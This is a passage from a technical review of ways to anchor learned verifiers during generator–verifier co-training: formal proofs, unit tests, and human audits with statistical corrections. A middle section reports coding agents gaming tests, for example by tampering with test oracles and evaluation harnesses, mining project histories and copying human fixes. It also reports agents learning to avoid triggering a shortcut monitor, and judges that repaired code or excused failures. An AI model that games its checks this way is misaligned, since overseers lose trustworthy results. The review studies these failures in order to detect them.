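| No formal proof found | 300 | 320 | 48% |

A failure only lowers the chance that a written proof is sound from 60% to 48%. Training the verifier to reject every proof in the last row would mislabel almost half of them, so it is safer to leave these proofs unlabelled.

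A formal *disproof* is much more informative. If the kernel accepts a proof that a faithfully translated statement is false, every written proof of that statement contains an error. Formally checking whole theorems can therefore show that an argument is wrong, but not that it is right. For true theorems, the verifier needs labels for individual steps or grades from experts, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

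### Training on steps that a program has checked

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids translation by having language models write solutions in a formal language from the start. Its method, FoVer, uses a program to label each step, then trains a process reward model, a verifier that scores solutions step by step, on those labels.

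Suppose a problem gives the premises "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and asks for a proof of C. A solution first derives B from A and "A implies B", which is correct. It then derives C from B and "A implies B", which is a mistake because it should have used "B implies C". The program tests each step by searching for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. The second step fails this test when A and B are true and C is false. The program labels the step wrong even though C follows from the original premises. The cubic example lost this distinction between a valid step and a correct conclusion.

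Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 40,000 reasoning steps, half of them wrong. They used Z3, an automatic logic solver, to label 20,000 steps of logical deduction, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, to label the other 20,000, which came from proofs about school-level word problems. They then tested the models on reasoning in ordinary language.

In the table, the ProcessBench score is the probability, in percent, that the verifier rates a correct step higher than a wrong one, so random ratings would score 50. In the other tests, the verifier picks one of seven solutions to each problem, and the score is the percentage of its picks that are correct.

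| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong steps in ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Picking solutions: mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Picking solutions: logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Picking solutions: whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Picking solutions: schedules, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
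| Picking solutions: questions from many fields, without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |

Formal training clearly improved the detection of wrong steps, about as much on olympiad problems as on school problems. It helped much less with picking solutions. Both gains in mathematics were statistically significant, but neither average gain in logic was. On tasks unlike the training data, Llama improved substantially on two of the three groups, while Qwen gained little. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, rose from 86.5% to 87.2% on a mixture of five tests.

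The baseline is the same models before verifier training, so some of the improvement may come from practice at judging steps rather than from the accuracy of the labels. Llama-based verifiers whose step labels came from sampled continuations are a better comparison. Two of them averaged 74.0% and 77.2% on schedules, object tracking and word sorting, while FoVer averaged 80.0%. This suggests that formal labels can compete with labels made directly from informal mathematics, though the verifiers also trained on different problems.

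Formal training may also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 245/45 to 5.44, which was harmless because the problem asked for an integer. The trained Llama verifier scored the step 0.68, whereas the untrained model had scored it 1.00.

It is unclear why formal labels help with informal reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that they help because the verifier's task is to output "correct" or "incorrect" whatever language the solution is in. *VeriBound* (2026), which studies the question mathematically, notes that no earlier theory related a verifier's accuracy on formally checked data to its errors on other tasks.

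FoVer also trained the verifier once, on a fixed dataset, while the generator stayed unchanged. In a co-trained system, formal steps could supply the known-answer part of the verifier's reward, and pseudo-labels could supply the rest. But formal code looks so different from prose that the verifier could easily tell the two apart and be strict only about code. The FoVer results show that formal training can carry over to prose, but not that it still would if pseudo-labels were training the verifier in the opposite direction.

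### Self-play without a learned verifier

When the task itself is formal, a developer can leave out the learned verifier. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model using Verus, a tool that checks whether Rust programs meet their formal specifications. The model alternates between writing a new specification and making several attempts at a program that satisfies it. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if Verus accepts the program and 0 otherwise. The specification receives a reward of 1 only if exactly one attempt succeeds, which favours problems that are difficult but possible.

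Verus cannot drift towards the model's mistakes, but the specifications can become useless. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output have the same length as the input, so a program that returned the list unsorted would pass. Yang's system filters out specifications with empty requirements, near-duplicates, and problems that no attempt solves. The proposer's reward also discourages trivial specifications, because they would usually let several attempts succeed and earn the proposer nothing.

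The initial model solved only 0.4% of the problems in Dafny2Verus, a benchmark of verified programming. At that rate, there is a 97% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Yang therefore began by training the model on its own verified outputs, which raised its success rate to 26.6%. Self-play then raised it to 81.5%, 15.8 percentage points higher than an earlier self-play method achieved.

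This result comes from test-time training, in which the model trains on material from the benchmark itself. Training on problems derived from the same benchmark gave success rates of 36.2% on MBPP and 17.2% on HumanEval, two other programming benchmarks. Yang used one model and one checker, and ran each experiment once. Giving partial credit for code with the right structure repeatedly lowered final performance in exploratory runs, though these were not a controlled comparison. The final system therefore uses structural features only to filter specifications.

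*ANCORA* avoids joint drift between a generator and a learned verifier, but it produces nothing that can judge proofs or explanations written in ordinary language. Program tests offer a similar option for code without formal specifications.

### Which problems get an anchor

Proof assistants can provide ground truth only for problems that somebody can state formally and a system can prove. Kamoi and colleagues chose school-level mathematics partly to keep the checking simple. Lean's public benchmark favours problems that mostly need only definitions already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.

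Longer statements may also be harder to translate. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author reviewed seven formalisations of theorems from research papers and found all four from withdrawn papers faithful, but none of the three from comparison papers. The comparison theorems tended to be longer, and translation failed for two others because they exceeded the model's limit. However, the formalising model had been chosen for its performance on the withdrawn papers, which could also explain the gap.

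Formalisation is improving quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and two months later it said the same work now took 30 hours. In November Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

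These advances let proof assistants check more mathematics, but much of what people ask AI systems to do has no formal statement. A proof assistant cannot check whether a medical summary is misleading, for example.

Selection also makes a verifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose 40% of problems have formal labels, and the verifier is right on 95% of those but only 75% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 83%, but it would score 95% on a test that uses only formal labels.

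### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the results came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that some unformalised results could contain mistakes. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

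OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but this is not an estimate of its error rate, because nobody had checked every manuscript with equal care.

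Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the majority of results, which lack Lean proofs. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anybody understood the proof. It had not yet passed review, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his comments from the Financial Times.

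A later OpenAI announcement shows that a correct formal proof can leave the main claim in dispute. In October the company said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, and described this as part of a famous prize problem. After a group of physicists released the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. If the objection is right, the kernel correctly checked a theorem that does not solve the part of the problem OpenAI claimed.

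A developer who used the 722 manuscripts to train a verifier could treat a Lean proof as evidence that a theorem is true, once someone had checked that the theorem was stated correctly in Lean. The manuscripts without Lean proofs should remain unlabelled, since most of them may be correct. The published set leaves out most of the model's failures, which Sutherland wants OpenAI to release. OpenAI keeps earlier versions online alongside its corrections, so some labels for the arguments themselves are public. The withdrawn proof with the sign error is a good example for training a verifier to find a specific fault.

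## What can unit tests and program execution anchor?

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. It needs no formal specification, so it can cover far more software than a proof assistant can. But a passing test involves three things that people often confuse. The *execution* is what the program did, which is a fact. The *test* is a claim, made by a person or a model, about what the program should do. The *intent* is what the user wanted, which may never have been written down in full.

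Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the divisors of a number, and a faulty program multiplies the exponents of the prime factors, as in the earlier example. The test "360 gives 24" exposes the fault because the program prints 6. The test "1 gives 1" is also correct, but the faulty program passes it, since 1 has no prime factors and an empty product equals 1. The faulty program also passes the test "360 gives 6", which is wrong. If the user wanted to exclude the number itself from the count, the first test is wrong too, because the answer should be 23.

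Neither the generator nor the verifier can change what a program does when it runs. A test is an anchor only if its expected output also comes from outside the pair, or if something outside the pair checks that output.

### One model writing programs and tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained a single model to write both programs and tests, using a method called CURE. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on all 16 tests and on trusted tests that come with the problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the trusted tests.

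This small example has four programs and three generated tests:

| Program | 360 gives 24 | 1 gives 1 | 360 gives 6 | All trusted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Correct program B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Multiplies the exponents | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves out the number itself | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Reward for the test** | **+2** | **+1** | **−1** | |

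A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. A generated test earns

*R* = *cW* − *w*,

where *W* is the number of wrong programs, *w* is the number of wrong programs that pass the test, and *c* is 1 if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. A test that all the correct programs pass therefore earns one point for each wrong program it catches. A test that any correct program fails loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

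A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that every correct program passes, but the test "1 gives 1" would then get the same reward as "360 gives 24". Wang and colleagues compared the two rewards using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Under the simpler reward, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time and wrong tests 14.7% of the time. Under the full reward, these rates were 36.5% and 9.1%.

### What stops a wrong program and a wrong test from confirming each other

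CURE trains without reference solutions, which are expensive to collect, but it needs trusted tests for each of its roughly 4,500 training problems, so it still depends on external ground truth. Wang and colleagues do use reference solutions in the evaluation, to measure how many generated tests are correct.

The trusted tests prevent mutual confirmation. In the table, the program that prints 6 passes the test that expects 6, but passing a generated test does not add to a program's reward. The test loses a point because the correct programs fail it. If the system rewarded programs for passing generated tests and had no trusted ones, both the program and the test could be rewarded for the same mistake.

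This protection depends on the model solving the problem at least once. If all 16 programs are wrong, they may all fail both a correct test and an absurd one, and the system cannot tell the two tests apart. If all 16 are correct, *W* and *w* are both 0 and every test earns the same reward. The model therefore learns to write tests from problems that it solves only some of the time.

After training, the trusted tests are gone, and the model picks whichever program passes the most of its own tests. Wang and colleagues show when this works. Let *p* be the share of generated tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong test. They assume that tests are independent and that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. The average lead that each test gives a correct program over a wrong one is then

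μ = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

As the number of tests grows, the chance that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative. With *p* = 0.7 and the error rates from the full reward, μ is 0.42. With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, μ is −0.06, so adding tests makes the correct program less likely to score higher. The paper's lower bound on the chance of a correct ranking with *m* tests, 1 − exp(−μ²*m*/8), is loose. At μ = 0.42 and 16 tests, the bound is only 29%.

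The independence assumption is doubtful because the same model writes the programs and the tests. A model that thinks the answer is the product of the exponents may write programs that return 6 and tests that expect 6. On that problem *b* is close to 1, whatever its average on other problems. In the paper's favour, writing a test is often easier than solving the problem. For example, a model could choose 12 as the input and list the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection can fail when tests are inaccurate, when the problem is ambiguous, or when the output has only two possible values.

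Training improved the tests much more than the programs. Averaged over two models and five benchmarks, test accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points, first-attempt program accuracy by 5.3, and accuracy after choosing among 16 programs by 9.0.

Wang and colleagues also used tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model as the only reward for a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the gains were similar to those from trusted tests. They call this "label-free" reinforcement learning, but the model that wrote the tests had learned from trusted ones. In this experiment, then, an anchored test writer could replace trusted tests for 150 steps. Wang and colleagues leave training without any labelled data to future work.

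### Rewards for each turn

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, also train one model in both roles, but the model works in turns. It writes a program, writes tests for it, reads the results from a Python interpreter, and revises the program. The rewards are as follows:

- The first program earns its pass rate on trusted tests. Each later program earns the change in pass rate since the previous one.
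- Each set of generated tests earns the share that a reference solution passes, plus the reward of the next program.
- The whole attempt earns five times the final pass rate, plus or minus 1 for its format.

The system gets its external ground truth from trusted tests and, unlike CURE, from a reference solution. During training, it runs a generated test on the model's program only if the reference solution passes that test, so the model cannot base its next revision on a wrong test.

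The score from the reference solution gives full marks to a test as simple as "1 gives 1", a weakness that CURE's reward was meant to avoid. Adding the next program's reward should help, since a test that finds no fault rarely leads to an improvement. This is safer than the shared reward that taught Jiang and colleagues' verifier to reject everything, because Jin and colleagues reward the *change* in pass rate, so a test gets no reward for failing a program that was already right. The program's reward doesn't include the tests' scores, which removes the incentive to write trivial code that is easy to test.

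On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 32.8%. The *ReVeal* model scored 34.8% on its first attempt, 36.7% after three turns and 38.7% after 25, although it had trained with at most three. It has no reference solution while revising, so the gain from revision depends on the model's own tests. The 25-turn run never turned a correct program into a wrong one. A version rewarded only for the final result broke 1.3% of its correct programs over eight turns and ended at 36.1%, compared with 37.7% for the full method.

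### Passing the tests by a shortcut

A trusted test can still reward the wrong behaviour if the generator finds an unintended way to pass it. Alibaba's Qwen team studied this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using agents that repair real software. Each task comes from a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that the project's maintainers accepted. The agent sees the code from before the change and a description of the problem, and the tests come from the pull request.

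The team reviewed attempts by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's recorded changes for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Weakens tests or changes their expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes which tests run, or how they run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
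| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code for the particular cases it can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses edits by guessing what the grader will do | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the human fix and may copy it | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for details of the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Only the last two were associated with above-average success. The Qwen team had deleted later changes from the project histories and cut network access where tasks did not need it, and it takes this result as a sign that those precautions worked. But agents may also try shortcuts more often on hard tasks, which would lower the pass rate even if the shortcuts helped. Some of the flagged behaviour is also fairly innocent. In one example of "tampering", an agent added a separate test file to reproduce a bug.

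The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that reads each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and penalises known shortcuts. At intervals, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts and adds new patterns to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests *and* triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In the paper's introduction, the team credits these changes to both the monitor and a judge that screens out bad tasks, but the experiment compares only training with and without the monitor.

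The total that passed, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because solutions with shortcuts that the monitor misses count as clean, and training taught the model to avoid triggering the monitor. People could estimate how many such shortcuts remain by reading a random sample of the clean solutions.

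### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves, so the verifier has to keep changing with it. The best evidence is the run without a monitor, in which the test pass rate could stay high while the rate of clean solutions fell sharply late in training. This run shows that one fixed reward failed, but not that the monitor had to be updated, because the comparison does not include a monitor with a fixed list of patterns. The paper leaves co-evolution of its evaluating agent and the generator to future work.

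The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide a nontrivial property of behaviour for every possible program. This rules out a perfect universal checker, but not a reliable checker for a particular task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose to 90% under a perfect arithmetic checker that never changed. A fixed reward may stop producing improvement once every attempt passes, but that is a different problem from rewarding wrong answers.

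The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a fixed reward becomes unreliable when the generator can find outputs that the reward overrates. Tests for real software usually allow such outputs. Updating the monitor does not fully solve this, because a learned reviewer proposes the monitor's new patterns, and a shortcut that the reviewer classifies as legitimate will still earn reward.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

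Some tests don't match their task even when nobody tries to exploit them. The Qwen team cites a task whose whole description is "do-while loop", although its tests also require support for a bitwise operator. Another test expects a misspelled message, so a program that spells it correctly fails.

To filter out such tasks, the team built a judge that explores the code and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. When given worked examples and the human fix, the judge assessed test matching with 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall against human labels. If "matching" is the positive label, as its name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks the judge passed on this check had tests that did not match the instructions. These percentages are consistent with only 47 matching tasks in the labelled set, so they are rough estimates. On clarity, the judge's precision was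 100% and its recall 83.1%.

Even heavily reviewed tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repair tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, with three experts reviewing each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

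Most of the faults cause false rejections. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One task from the Python tool pylint requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

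These errors are especially harmful in training because they favour memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description never specified, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. A verifier trained on such labels would learn to reject sound solutions that differ from the human one and to accept recalled ones.

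OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number could be higher.

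This audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agent review did so in only 4.1%. The gap matters for automated screening because false acceptances are the errors a generator can learn to exploit. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

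The Qwen team's clean-solution figures come from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The figures therefore depend on flawed tests in those two benchmarks as well as on the monitor's definition of a shortcut.

### Teaching a verifier that judges in words

Test results can label a written verdict just as an answer key can, as they did for the verifier in *$V_1$*. They can also check part of a critique, which an answer key cannot. For example, if a critique says that a program gives the wrong answer for the input 12, running the program shows what it returns, and a trusted expected output shows whether that is wrong. Running the program can't check a complaint that the code is hard to maintain. A failed test also doesn't show that the critique found the right cause, since a program can fail for a reason the verifier never mentioned.

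Jin and colleagues cite results for CTRL, a critic trained by reinforcement learning to comment on programs without running them. Five rounds of its critiques raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's accuracy on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench to 33.4%. The same model reached 29.6% when it critiqued its own programs and 32.9% with GPT-4o as the critic. It also broke fewer correct programs when revising with CTRL's critiques (0.9%) than with its own (3.0%). These results suggest that training can make code critiques more useful, though they measure the revised programs and not whether each critique was true.

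The Qwen team used tests to choose a judge's instructions rather than to train the judge. The judge scored complete software projects that models had built from written descriptions, and the team compared its scores with results from the original projects' tests. Early versions of the judge often read the code without running it. Some repaired the generator's code before grading it, ran the generator's tests instead of writing their own, or excused failures. Running the generator's tests is especially risky because a test that shares the program's mistake will pass.

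Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the judge picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%. A longer set of rules lowered it to 59.6%. The team chose the best instructions using the same 104 tasks, so 67.4% is probably a little optimistic. The team then used a judge to select training examples for another model. That model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 when trained on a random selection of the same size and 24.8 when trained on all the examples, about twice as many.

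Execution can also give a judge better evidence without supplying labels. When the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages, longer code could mislead judges given only the code and still screenshots. A judge given the results of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page led to better results on test tasks, and the model's output length stayed stable.

For arguments in ordinary language, program execution is mostly useful for refuting claims rather than proving them. A short program could expose the false factorisation in the flawed cubic proof by evaluating both sides at a single point, but a claim about all numbers may still be false after passing a million such checks.

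## How do held-out audits and human spot-checks reveal drift?

Proof assistants and program tests can't provide a trusted label for many outputs, so developers have to rely on people to check them. People can check only a small share of what a generator produces. An audit uses that share to estimate how often the verifier is wrong on all of the generator's current outputs.

### One audit, step by step

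Suppose we audit a verifier that has accepted 7,000 of the generator's 10,000 solutions to problems that neither model trains on.

1. Take the solutions from the current generator. Older ones would test the verifier on mistakes that the generator may no longer make.
2. Group the solutions by verifier score and problem difficulty, and sample each group separately. The simplest version has two groups, with 300 accepted and 300 rejected solutions.
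3. Have experts label the sample without seeing the verifier's verdict or critique, or knowing which group a solution came from.
4. Scale each group's results up to its full size and calculate both error rates.
5. Compare the rates with those from earlier rounds, keeping the mix of problems and the grading instructions the same.
6. Apply a rule, written before the audit, for when to continue, retrain the verifier, roll back or stop.

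The table shows two audits with invented numbers.

| | Earlier round | Current round |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions the verifier accepts | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong solutions among 300 accepted | 29 | 78 |
| Correct solutions among 300 rejected | 33 | 27 |
| False-accept rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% |
| Solutions that are correct | 67% | 55% |

In the current round, 78 of 300 sampled accepted solutions are wrong (26%), which implies about 1,820 wrong solutions among all 7,000 accepted. Of 300 sampled rejected solutions, 273 are wrong (91%), which implies about 2,730 among all 3,000 rejected. The false-accept rate is therefore about 1,820 / (1,820 + 2,730) = 40%. The accept rate stayed at 70% throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the drift. Allowing for sampling error, the false-accept rate rose by between 12 and 27 points. This sample was too small to detect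 a rise of five points.

If the false-accept rate rises while the generator is still improving, retraining the verifier on newly labelled solutions may be enough. Here the generator got worse and has probably learned to produce whatever the verifier overrates, so it is safer to return both models to the last checkpoint that passed an audit. If the drift comes back after a rollback, or if experts can no longer label the outputs reliably, the developer should stop.

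Few co-training runs have published figures like these. Chen and Pan's five rounds of image training are the closest example, but their outside judges were models. Shao and colleagues, whose proofs most needed human audits, gave no error rates by round. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes *IMO-Bench*, a set of olympiad-style tests, and compares an automatic proof grader with human experts across 170 internal models. On 14 public models, the grader's average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But correlation is a poor way to detect drift, because it would stay the same if the automatic grader gave every model ten extra points.

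### How many solutions to label

To estimate an error rate *p* to within *d* at 95% confidence, an audit needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

labels. For a false-accept rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456. These must all be *wrong* solutions, because the false-accept rate is a share of wrong solutions. If 40% of the generator's outputs are wrong, experts would have to label about 1,140 random outputs to find 456 wrong ones. If only 10% are wrong, they would have to label about 4,560. Audits of this kind therefore become more expensive as the generator improves.

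Experts can label fewer solutions by checking only those the verifier accepts. If they find no errors among 300 of them, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is probably below 1%, since a true share of 1% would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, can still be higher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of those and 8% of the wrong ones. It accepts 855 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of accepted solutions are wrong even though the false-accept rate is 8%.

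A small audit can find no errors even when the verifier makes them. In *QED* (2026), a system that attempts open mathematical problems, a GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. With so few cases, up to 16% of such acceptances could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. The audit also doesn't measure how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

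For research mathematics, even a few dozen labels take a lot of work. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished problems and had 39 solutions to grade. They recruited 30 specialists, gave each solution to two or three of them, and replaced the systems' names with animal names. Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. This is a good model for a blind audit, but 39 solutions are too few to measure a 5% error rate. Even if all 39 were wrong and a verifier rejected every one, its false-accept rate could still be about 7%.

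### Correcting the accept rate

Once an audit has estimated the verifier's error rates, a developer can use them to correct the accept rate on outputs that nobody has labelled:

true rate = (accept rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate).

The true-accept rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts. With an accept rate of 0.70, a false-accept rate of 0.20 and a true-accept rate of 0.95, the estimated share of solutions that are correct is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.67. If the false-accept rate has risen unnoticed to 0.40, the actual share is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.55, but the developer still reports 0.67.

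This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to model judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. They also worked out how to divide those labels when a developer can choose the mix, as with known-answer problems. The best number of wrong solutions for each correct one is roughly

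(1 / accept rate − 1) · √(false-accept rate / false-reject rate).

With the original rates above, the ratio of wrong to correct solutions is 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, so 200 labels should cover about 92 wrong solutions and 108 correct ones. They suggest starting with a pilot of ten of each because the error rates are unknown at first.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the danger of reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers to correct its scores for another's. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, close to guessing. Reusing error rates in this subject made the weaker model appear better, with high confidence. In simulations where the two indices differed enough, correcting scores with reused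 rates was worse than not correcting them. Two checkpoints of one generator are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but in co-training the verifier changes too, so each audit should estimate the error rates again.

Correction also fails when the verifier reports no problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a model that monitors transaction agents, points out that without independent human labels, a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. A monitor that never detects failures would also report 0%.

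### Combining a few human labels with many machine judgments

Developers could ignore the verifier and simply count how many of the labelled solutions are correct. This is unbiased but imprecise, because the sample is small. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human count and uses the verifier to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ · (accept rate on all outputs − accept rate on the labelled sample).

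Suppose experts label 200 random outputs and find 52% correct. The verifier accepts 67% of those 200 but 70% of all 10,000, which suggests the sample was a little harder than average. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 + (70 − 67) = 55%. The verifier's tendency to accept too much cancels out because it raises both accept rates. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For a verifier with a false-accept rate of 40% and a true-accept rate of 95%, the best λ is about 0.65, which gives 54%.

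*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with the older correction. The table compares the two methods' margins of error for the two audits above, in percentage points at 95% confidence, assuming 200 random outputs with expert labels and a very large number of verifier judgments.

| | Human count alone | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
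| False-accept rate 20% | ±6.5 | ±5.4 | ±4.2 |
| False-accept rate 40% | ±6.9 | ±9.3 | ±5.5 |

After the drift, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the verifier. Lee and colleagues found that a judge equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for their correction to beat a human count. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

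Lee and colleagues showed that the older correction stays unbiased when the labelled set contains a different share of correct answers from the set being evaluated, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. PPI can be biased when the shares differ. This advantage matters little for an audit that draws its sample from the generator's current outputs, so PPI++ is usually the better choice there.

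*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings it found in practice were even smaller. The saving is larger in the first row of the table, where 200 labels become as informative as about 490, but there the verifier judges about 90% of solutions correctly and the generator gets only 67% right. The saving would be smaller with a strong generator and a verifier of similar ability.

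### Estimating the error rate during training

An audit every few hundred steps could miss a fast change. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false-reject rate continuously, through what they call appeals. A fixed program checks each final answer against the answer key, and a small language model, TinyV, rechecks a random fraction of the answers the program rejects.

Suppose the program accepts 400 of 1,000 solutions and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejected solutions and labels 10 of them correct. Since this sample is a tenth of the rejections, the estimated number of false rejections is 10 / 0.1 = 100. If every accepted solution is correct, there are 500 correct solutions in all, and the false-reject rate is 100 / 500 = 20%. The system averages this estimate with those from recent steps, so it tracks changes in the generator without fluctuating as much from batch to batch.

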